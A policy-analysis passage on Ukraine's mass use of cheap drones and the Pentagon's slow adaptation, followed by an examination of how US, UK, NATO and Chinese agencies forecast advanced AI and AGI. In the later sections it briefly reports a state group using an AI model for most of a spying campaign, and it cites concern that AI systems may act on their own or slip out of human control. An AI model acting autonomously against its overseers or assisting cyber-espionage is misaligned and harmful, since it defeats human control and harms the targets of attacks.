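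Ukraine has used small drones on a much larger scale since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. One first-person-view (FPV) drone cost $400, according to *Ukraine Kills Russia's $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* (Chiu, 2026). Ukraine expected to make 6 million to 7 million FPV drones in 2026, according to *Pentagon Admits US Is Far Behind Ukraine in Drone Production* (Zakharchenko, 2026). *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that President Zelensky put output of all types at 10 million a year and set a target of 20 million. Zelensky recalled that people had doubted his earlier promise of 1 million.

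Ukraine's General Staff counted 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded in September 2026 and attributed 32,739 (71 per cent) to drones. Rushton (2026), in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, adds that the defence ministry says it has video of every drone casualty. Ukrainian units earn points for verified hits and exchange them for equipment, which gives them a reason to film everything but also to overstate their hits. Artillery crews can rarely film their results as well, so the drones' share may be somewhat too high.

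Other figures measure different things. The Australian Army Research Centre attributes about 80 per cent of battlefield casualties and 60 to 70 per cent of Russian equipment losses to drones. Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, put their share of strikes at 95 per cent. In the foreword to the UK Government's *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025), the defence secretary says only that drones now kill more people in Ukraine than traditional artillery does. That is the safest of these claims, though nearly all the evidence comes from one side in the war.

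The effect on tactics is clearer. Drones make movement dangerous up to 20 kilometres from the front, and a Ukrainian military spokesman said in September 2026 that Russia had largely stopped using tanks in assaults. Cheap drones therefore count as a disruptive technology, at least against massed armoured attacks.

Much of the drones' effect comes from their numbers. Ukraine produces 6 million to 7 million FPV drones a year. That is at least 500,000 a month, or roughly 15 to 18 for every Russian soldier its drones killed or seriously wounded in September. Russian jamming stops many of them, and others hit vehicles and buildings. An army can afford to lose weapons at that rate only if they are nearly disposable.

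### Warnings before 2022

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published the best-known early warnings. In January 2014, Robert Work and Shawn Brimley argued that robotics, miniaturisation and other technologies would reshape warfare (described in Waxman 2014, *CNAS Report on War in the Robotic Age*). That August, Scharre (2014) argued in *Report Preview* that rising costs were shrinking the number of aircraft and ships, and that cheap unmanned systems could bring large numbers back to the battlefield. His full report on robot swarms came out in October, and in an article that month, CNAS's *The Coming Swarm* (2014), he predicted "significant and perhaps surprising changes in warfare".

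Scharre (2015) also foresaw that the technology would spread beyond the United States. He told the Senate Armed Services Committee that weapons American forces had used but never faced "are finding their way into the hands of potential adversaries". He expected the changes to unfold over "the coming decades", which was too vague a timeframe for budget planning.

These warnings reached the top of the Pentagon, because Work became deputy defence secretary a few months after his report appeared. In one of the experiments that followed, in October 2016, three fighter jets released 103 small drones over California, and the drones flew in formation without a pilot for each one. The Pentagon did not order large numbers of them.

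The Army's 2017 strategy for robots described swarming as a method that "overwhelms targets by using mass and attrition". Its goals for 2031 to 2040 included reconnaissance by the Army's own swarms.

A 2018 National Academies study predicted that adversaries would be able to use coordinated groups of tens to hundreds of small drones by 2025, much earlier than the Army expected. It found the Army's planning periods "significantly out of sync" with the technology, since the "near term" ran to 2025 and the "mid-term" to 2035. The committee used periods of two or three years instead, and thought reliable predictions beyond eight years were practically impossible. It warned that the danger to infantry on foot and lightly armoured vehicles could soon exceed what the Army's protection standards allowed.

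The 2014 edition of the British Ministry of Defence's Global Strategic Trends forecast that many more people and states would use unmanned systems by 2045.

| | Technology | Timing | Military effect | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pentagon roadmaps, from 2001** | Yes, mostly large drones | Roughly | For American use, much less as a threat | Yes, for large drones |
| **CNAS, 2014–15** | Yes | "The coming decades" | Yes, a return of mass | Experiments |
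| **UK Global Strategic Trends, 2014** | In general terms | By 2045 | Loosely | None known |
| **US Army robot strategy, 2017** | Yes | The 2030s for swarms, too late | Yes | Plans for the Army's own robots |
| **National Academies, 2018** | Yes | By 2025 | Yes, for infantry and light vehicles | A joint defence office in 2020, but no proof that the study led to it |

The National Academies study did best, but it had the shortest forecast horizon. Its committee also had an advantage over earlier forecasters because Islamic State had already shown what hobby drones could do.

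### What the warnings left out

Most of the warnings were about sophisticated drones, but the drones that changed the war in Ukraine were mostly simple. The 2018 committee defined a swarm as about 40 or more drones that follow shared rules, and it worried about drones that would share data and choose targets together. It did not discuss the Army's defences against single drones in detail, partly because it thought them relevant and often very successful. Most FPV drones in Ukraine have had their own human pilot. The Army's problem turned out to be single drones in far greater numbers than anyone had planned for.

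Forecasters also misjudged the price. The committee estimated that a drone assembled from commercial parts typically cost around $10,000. Some FPV drones, which are built this way, now cost $400. At $10,000 each, 6 million drones would cost $60 billion, which hardly any country could afford. At $400 each, they would cost $2.4 billion, about the price of one American destroyer.

Shipment estimates were public, so anyone could have asked what would happen if a government at war bought hobby drones at the rate that the public did. According to one estimate that the committee quoted, worldwide shipments of small drones rose from 1.6 million in 2014 to 4.3 million in 2015. Ukraine alone now makes more FPV drones in a year than the 2015 total.

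The main surprise about cheap drones was the scale on which they were used. Forecasters had identified the technology years earlier, and one forecast from the 1990s put the arrival of armed swarms at 2020. The ways drones were used were less surprising, because soldiers had seen Islamic State drop grenades from quadcopters in 2016 and 2017. Some uses were still surprising, such as drones taking over work that armies had given to artillery and tanks.

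There is a good argument that armies were right not to buy millions of small drones in 2018. *Mass Precision Strike*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, finds that a drone system needs new software, sensors or radios every six to 12 weeks to keep working against enemy countermeasures, so most of a stockpile from 2018 would have been useless by 2022. Forces News reports that Justin Bronk, a RUSI analyst, also warns against relying too heavily on drones because Russia now has the best defences against them.

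This argument applies much better to attack drones than to defences. An army that expected its enemies to have drones needed guns, jammers and trained lookouts, whether or not it thought it should buy drones itself. It could also have prepared factories to make drones quickly, which is close to Danzig's advice to build factories that can switch products.

### Why warnings did not become equipment

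Responsibility for defence against small drones was scattered. The US Army had removed air-defence units from its brigades in the early 2000s, after deciding that the brigades no longer faced a serious threat from the air now that the Soviet Union was gone. By the time of the 2018 study, the remaining units belonged to headquarters above the corps, far from the infantry platoons that had to deal with quadcopters. The officials who planned the study had to consult the Army's training headquarters and its separate centres for artillery and air defence, for infantry and armour, and for cyber operations. Army documents also differed in how they defined "mid-term". The Pentagon did not set up a joint office for defence against small drones until 2020, about three years after the battle of Mosul.

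Scharre and Brimley (2014) had predicted a second obstacle in *20YY*, writing that without a clear vision of the future force, "bureaucratic inertia and existing programs of record will carry the day". Each service had officers and contractors who depended on its aircraft, tanks or ships. A $400 drone had no such supporters, and until recently an American soldier could hardly make a career of flying one. This lack of support probably mattered more than open hostility to drones, since the Army did use a few small loitering munitions in Afghanistan from 2012.

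Purchasing rules added delay. In Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025), a member of that team complained that adversaries were fielding new equipment in the time Britain took to draft a requirement. If a drone needs updating every six to 12 weeks, a ministry that takes two years to get from a requirement to a contract will miss between 9 and 17 updates, and its soldiers will get a drone designed for an earlier stage of the war.

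Defending against drones was also very expensive. American troops have at times used interceptors costing millions of dollars against drones worth about $50,000, according to C-UAS Hub's *Think tank warns US is unprepared for mass drone threats*. Ukraine has a cheaper alternative, a small drone that hunts other drones. A Ukrainian charity that funds these interceptor drones says each costs under $2,000, according to Powers (2026), *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*. Suppose an attacker sends 100 drones at $50,000 each, or $5 million in total. If a missile costs $2 million and always hits, and it takes five interceptor drones to bring down one attacker, stopping all 100 would cost $200 million with missiles or less than $1 million with interceptor drones.

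| Defence | Shots needed | Cost to the defender | Compared with the attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Missiles at $2 million** | 100 | $200 million | 40 times as much |
| **Interceptor drones at $2,000** | 500 | $1 million | One-fifth as much |

Each missile might still be worth firing. If a drone has a 20 per cent chance of destroying a $19 million helicopter, the expected loss is $3.8 million, which is more than the missile costs. A commander can be right to fire every time and still run out of missiles, and the enemy can buy another 100 drones long before a factory can replace the missiles. The table leaves out the radars and trained crews that interceptor drones also need, but these would have to cost a great deal to reverse the result.

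Marshall's office had wanted Moscow to overspend on air defence, but the United States has often paid more than its opponents when defending against cheap drones. The 2018 committee warned that counter-drone systems often cost significantly more than the drones they stop, so the Pentagon knew about the imbalance well before it became urgent in the Middle East.

Money was only part of the problem. The Pentagon has funded counter-drone systems for nearly a decade, but CNAS's *Countering the Swarm* (2025) blames "insufficient scale and urgency" for the poor results. In January 2024 an Iranian-made drone killed three American soldiers and injured 40 at a base in Jordan. American forces had detected it well before it struck but dismissed it as "possibly birds or trash", according to The Washington Times (2025). Better training could have helped there as much as a better interceptor.

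### Adapting after the surprise

NATO countries were slow to respond even after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. More than two years later, CEPA (2024), a Washington think tank, was still recommending that the alliance clearly assess what drones and defences it needed. In June 2025 Britain promised £4 billion for drones and other autonomous systems and £1 billion for defensive lasers, according to The Independent's *Healey announces £5 billion for military drones and lasers*.

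In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By most accounts it produced hundreds. Under its $1.1 billion successor, Drone Dominance, the Pentagon planned to order fewer than 200,000 drones by February 2027, Zakharchenko reports. Ukraine makes that many first-person-view (FPV) drones in 10 to 12 days.

On 29 June 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed a memo putting a new office in charge of drones. The Pentagon announced the office on 1 July. According to *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (Scanlon, 2026), it covers small drones, unmanned boats, ground robots, counter-drone systems and the software that guides them. It can order the services to move money between programmes and can stop any system it covers from reaching the field. It also took over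 the task force that leads American defence against small drones and the group responsible for mass-producing cheap ones.

The largest programmes, including the Air Force's planned unmanned combat jets, stayed with the services. That division fits the history fairly well, since the services had managed large drones tolerably but neglected small ones.

On 30 September Hegseth went further and announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, with a four-star commander and powers like those of a military service. The Pentagon needs Congress to pass legislation and hopes to establish the command on 1 October 2027, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). In the meantime a team called Project Agincourt will test ways of linking front-line units directly with engineers and companies. The Pentagon is also creating career paths for drone specialists, which should give small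 drones some of the supporters they lacked.

Scanlon reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request included $53.6 billion for autonomous drone platforms. Counter-drone technology brought the total to $74 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026).

It is too early to know whether the reorganisation will work, and some signs are mixed. Under the June memo, the drone office's director was to report to the deputy defence secretary. By 2 October the office had a new chief executive, Owen West, who would report directly to Hegseth, according to a source quoted in *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes 'leave of absence'* (Vincent, 2026). Each service will also set up its own component of the new command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous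 Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). Components are normal for American commands, but they could let the services recover some of the control that the July office took from them.

The United States took about nine years from the battle of Mosul to put one office in charge of both small drones and the defences against them. Ukraine went from a disputed promise of 1 million drones a year to 10 million in under three years, while fighting on its own territory. The comparison is a little unfair, because a country fighting for survival can ignore rules that a peacetime ministry can't. But it suggests that the Pentagon's delay had more to do with organisation than with engineering.

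Hegseth also started Project Meridian, a forecasting effort to study the future of warfare. Its leaders are Elon Musk, the former House speaker Newt Gingrich, and Palmer Luckey, who co-founded the drone maker Anduril. Luckey and Musk know far more than most defence planners about making things cheaply, and earlier forecasters were most wrong about price. Both also run companies that sell to the Pentagon. Marshall's staff had no programme to defend, whereas Luckey's company could profit from a forecast that the Pentagon will need many more drones.

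## How are defence and intelligence agencies forecasting advanced AI?

The Pentagon set up its drone office years after small drones had surprised it, and Congress tried to start earlier on advanced AI. Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, required the defence secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee's subject is AI more advanced than any that exists, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed human abilities across most tasks.

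### What the law asks for

The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, according to the full text of the law in AGORA's database of AI laws, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025). Its members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, the officials in charge of buying, research, intelligence and finance, and the Pentagon's chief AI officer. They must meet at least every three months. The deputy secretary must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part of the report. The committee's mandate expires at the end of 2027.

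Its duties draw clearly on three of the four approaches.

| Duty | Nearest approach |
|---|---|
| **Follow the models, chips and other technologies that could lead to AGI** | Horizon scanning |
| **Assess rivals' progress, including any pursuit of AGI** | Technology intelligence |
| **Study rivals' doctrine, and what advanced AI would do to American commanders, training and budgets** | Net assessment |
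| **Write a policy and strategy for adopting and controlling advanced AI** | Planning, but with no duty to use scenarios |

Congress asked for analysis over several time horizons, but it didn't ask the committee to consider more than one possible future. It also didn't define AGI. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used IBM's definition, under which AGI could match people at any task. Other definitions require only expert-level performance in many fields, which could arrive years sooner. Two committee members could therefore agree on how AI will progress and still give very different dates for AGI.

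The committee's schedule also fits poorly with the budget cycle. The Pentagon normally sends Congress its budget request in early February, so officials will have almost finished the fiscal 2028 request when the committee reports. The first request the findings could shape from the start is for fiscal 2029, due in early 2028, after the committee has expired. That money would arrive in October 2028 unless officials moved funds sooner.

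### Does the committee exist?

As of early December, there was no public record that the Pentagon had set up the committee or held a meeting. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, had found no evidence of either published by 30 June. The law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce these steps, so the committee may be working unannounced.

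Cameron Stanley, the chief AI officer and by law a member of the committee, addressed a House subcommittee on 14 May, six weeks after the deadline. His *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) covers targeting software, drone swarms and new data centres, but mentions neither the committee nor AGI.

Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. If it started late, it might meet only three or four times before reporting. They worry that its busy members will delegate the work to subordinates, who will write something that satisfies Congress and postpone the hard disagreements. The Pentagon's record elsewhere makes this plausible. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the Pentagon's office for the responsible use of AI had filled three of its 10 authorised posts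 by February 2026.

The White House has moved faster on its own project. It announced an accord with AI companies on 29 September (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*), and its AI task force had adopted a charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). However, the task force is meant to carry out an agreement and does not have the committee's duty to forecast.

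### Intelligence on private laboratories

On 3 March 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sent Hegseth a letter with questions for the committee, which his office published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy* (2026). He wrote that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had "caught much of our national security community by surprise" the year before. DeepSeek had published a technical report on its main model about a month before American share prices fell in January 2025, so secrecy explains little of that surprise.

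Many of the questions resemble those that Cold War analysts asked about Soviet missiles, but the answers lie in different places.

| What Banks wants to know | Where the evidence is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **How far are Chinese models behind American ones?** | Tests of released models | The best models may be unreleased |
| **Can analysts predict a Chinese model before its release?** | Papers, hiring, chip supplies | Analysts need to record and score their predictions |
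| **Could China hide a data centre?** | Power, cooling, chip shipments, building patterns | The building doesn't show what its computers are doing |
| **Is a laboratory close to AI that rapidly improves AI?** | Records of how much research its models do | The company holds the records |
| **How might China sabotage American laboratories?** | Security incidents inside American companies | Companies may not notice or report them |

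The data-centre question is the closest to counting missile sites. Stanley says that the largest computing centres the Pentagon plans for itself will each need at least 100 megawatts, about the average electricity use of 80,000 American homes. Satellite images would almost certainly show the power lines and cooling equipment. But a data centre that trains a military model may look just like one that runs a shopping site, whereas photo interpreters in 1961 could compare a suspected missile base with a known one. Once a model is finished, its owner can also run it at many smaller sites.

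Banks's question about predicting releases is the most useful, because the Pentagon could score the answers. Before each major Chinese release, analysts could write down the probability that the model will pass certain tests. Companies release models several times a year, so within two years the analysts would have a record of scored forecasts, which missile analysts could not have built.

Banks also wants the committee to tell the intelligence agencies which questions matter most. He is right that someone should, because the technology section of the agencies' 2026 threat assessment is part of a general survey for Congress and can't be used to decide what a commander should buy. In the 2025 edition, the agencies judged that China almost certainly had a strategy to replace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. This was a judgement about China's aims, which is much easier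 to make than one about whether China will succeed. The Chinese government had published a very similar goal for 2030 in 2017.

Stanley's own comparison of the two countries shows how easily such work can go wrong. He cited estimates that the Chinese state had invested $150 billion to $300 billion over recent decades in the energy and computing behind AI, against tens of billions in coordinated US federal spending. That leaves out most of the American side, since he had said earlier in the same statement that American private companies spent more than $400 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. A net assessor would have to count public and private spending in both countries, then estimate how much of each the armed forces could use.

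### A permanent office, and a new name

In June 2026 a House member proposed a remedy for several of the committee's weaknesses. Harrigan (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the chief AI officer, with no expiry date. It would have to:

- define tiers of AGI by what each could do, for example in cyberattacks or biological weapons
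- run war games and write response plans for AI crises, including how to work with AI developers
- set up a cell to track China's progress and write a classified assessment at least once a year
- review the safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves
- assess whether the Pentagon should run its own secure project to build AGI

At least half of the technical staff would need a graduate degree in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience. The amendment supplies the scenarios, definitions and expertise that Section 1535 lacks.

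Its weakness is that it puts the analysts under the chief AI officer, whose main job is to spread AI through the armed forces. The office that tracks the Chinese threat would therefore also benefit if that threat were larger. The US Air Force had the same conflict of interest when it estimated Soviet missile numbers.

The House adopted the amendment in July by voice vote. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists it in a bundle of 54 amendments, which also covered dental anaesthesia and the naming of a warship. The rules allowed up to 40 minutes of debate on the bundle, or about 44 seconds per amendment. The House Rules Committee's one-line summary described the amendment as a way to track Chinese AI and counter hostile AI, and did not use the term AGI. The vote is therefore weak evidence that most members want the Pentagon to prepare for AGI.

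The House passed the annual defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. Congress was still working on it in early December, and the initiative will become law only if the final text includes it.

The office that would run it, the Chief Digital and AI Office, is now called the Super Intelligence Office, according to Vincent (2026) in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. In September President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their reports, websites and job titles. The office's website now names only two officials, and an unnamed source told Vincent that several senior posts were empty.

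The department's redefinition of "superintelligence" damages forecasting. Researchers normally use the word for possible future systems that far exceed human abilities, but if a Pentagon plan now promised super intelligence in every brigade by 2028, it might mean a chatbot. The order doesn't change existing law, so the committee must still report on "artificial general intelligence". The law doesn't define that term, and the department has redefined the word for AI more advanced than that.

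### Britain, NATO and China

The British government has used scenarios for the longer term and firm judgements for the near term. In 2023, the Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030, including one in which AI disappoints. In May 2025, the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, judged that AI would almost certainly make cyber intrusions more effective in the period to 2027, and that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before then.

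That second forecast was tested within six months. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model to do 80 to 90 per cent of the work in a spying campaign. People still made some key decisions, so the forecast held, though probably by a smaller margin than the forecasters expected. Publishing it was useful because readers could see how close it came to being wrong.

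NATO commits itself to much less, and its 2025 outlook treats AI only as part of a broad trend. In July 2024 it had to revise its AI strategy, less than three years after adopting the first one. ChatGPT had been released in between. China has gone furthest in naming dates. Its 2017 plan set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030, but these were targets for officials to meet rather than forecasts.

| | Looks ahead to | How far it commits itself |
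|---|---|---|
| **UK Government Office for Science, 2023** | 2030 | Five futures, none of them a prediction |
| **UK National Cyber Security Centre, 2025** | 2027 | Dated judgements with stated likelihoods |
| **NATO outlook, 2025** | 2045 | A broad trend |
| **China's AI plan, 2017** | 2030 | Dated national targets |
| **US Section 1535, 2025** | Several horizons, none specified | Orders forecasts but makes none |

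The British arrangement best fits the evidence on accuracy, since forecasters do better over short periods. Its weakness is in connecting the two kinds of work. A cyber forecast for 2027 or a scenario for 2030 is little help to a defence planner buying a ship that will serve until 2060.

### Progress in months, evidence in companies

In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete unaided, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, the tasks would become about 2.4 times as long in the ten months between the steering committee's set-up deadline and its report. They would become about 18 times as long between the passage of the law and October 2028, when a budget shaped by the report could first release money.

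That trend can't be relied on to hold for three years, and a test is not the same as an attack on a real network. But Kott's measure of battlefield firepower has doubled only about every 15 years. Offices designed for that pace can spend a year on a study without losing much, whereas a year-long AI study may describe models that nobody uses any more.

American rules are adapting unevenly. Basumallik and colleagues note that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave agencies 120 days to update their purchasing so that they could adopt the most advanced models quickly. Under a section of the 2026 defence act, the Pentagon has until January 2028 to finish assessing the major AI systems it already uses. This requirement covers only systems with at least 500 users a year, and the most capable models may have far fewer.

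The other novelty is that AI developers hold much of the evidence. A government can test a released model, but the developer knows what its next model can do, how much computing it used and how far it speeds up the company's own research. Anthropic could report the 2025 spying campaign because the attackers were using its model. American intelligence agencies can't spy on domestic companies as they did on Soviet design bureaus, because the law limits spying on Americans.

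Agencies depend on cooperation from AI developers, and relations vary. Basumallik and colleagues mention a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over contract terms in February. The September accord brought in six developers (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*), and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let the industry set up a body to write its own safety and security standards. This might give officials earlier warning, but it would also leave them relying on companies that profit when governments expect AI to become much more powerful soon, and that may prefer not to disclose its dangers.

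### Several futures or the worst one

Banks wrote that nobody knows whether progress will be fast or slow, and that the Pentagon should prepare for "a variety of possibilities". Researchers at RAND have made this case more fully. In 2025 Barry Pavel and colleagues described eight futures with AGI, which differ largely in how concentrated its development is. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, also of RAND, listed five problems that AGI could cause: a decisive new weapon, a broader shift in power between countries, amateurs able to make weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and instability as countries race to develop AGI. They warned that work on one problem can make another worse. For example, a country that rushes to get the decisive weapon first may frighten its rivals and set off a crisis.

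Others think that some outcomes are so bad that they should dominate planning. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a survey in which dozens of current and former American officials put the chance that humans lose control of AI at 10 per cent or more. People who are already worried may be likelier to answer such a survey, but the figure needn't be exact to matter. In the earlier example of a rival's missile, a ministry facing a 10 per cent chance did best to wait. It would do better to hedge if being caught unprepared cost $42 billion instead of $30 billion, and losing control of advanced AI could cost vastly more.

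Defence planners preparing for the worst face two worst cases that call for conflicting policies. In his talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, distinguishes a race with China for economic and military supremacy from a race towards AGI itself, where the danger comes from the technology. He warns that "conflating these races invites catastrophe". Planners who most fear a Chinese lead will want fewer delays, while those who most fear losing control of AI will want more testing, even if it takes longer.

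Hegseth chose between them in his AI strategy of January 2026. The memo (Department of War, 2026) describes AI as redefining warfare, and GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes its claim that commercial innovation is accelerating. Basumallik and colleagues quote its central judgement, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting an AI system to do what its makers intend. This is a forecast about which mistake would do more harm. It may be right for a tool that sorts maintenance records, but it is much harder to defend for the systems Section 1535 covers, because nobody has yet seen what those systems do when they go wrong.

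The missile gap shows the danger of the first kind of worst-case planning, because the American build-up that followed left the Soviet Union with a real gap to close. An exaggerated estimate of Chinese AI could have a similar effect more quickly, because a company can start a training run much sooner than a government can build a missile base.

Planning for several futures is the better choice, provided that they include both worst cases and planners look for measures that help in each. One such measure is protecting the files that contain a trained model. This keeps a rival from stealing the lead, makes it harder for a dangerous system to spread, and would waste fairly little money if AI progressed less than expected. Another is hiring people who can test models. Harrigan's amendment calls for both, but the January strategy's preference for speed gives officials a reason to put off either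 one. Harder decisions, such as whether to delay a powerful system that China might soon match, depend on how AI actually develops. For those, the committee would need to name in advance the test results that would make it slow down or speed up.
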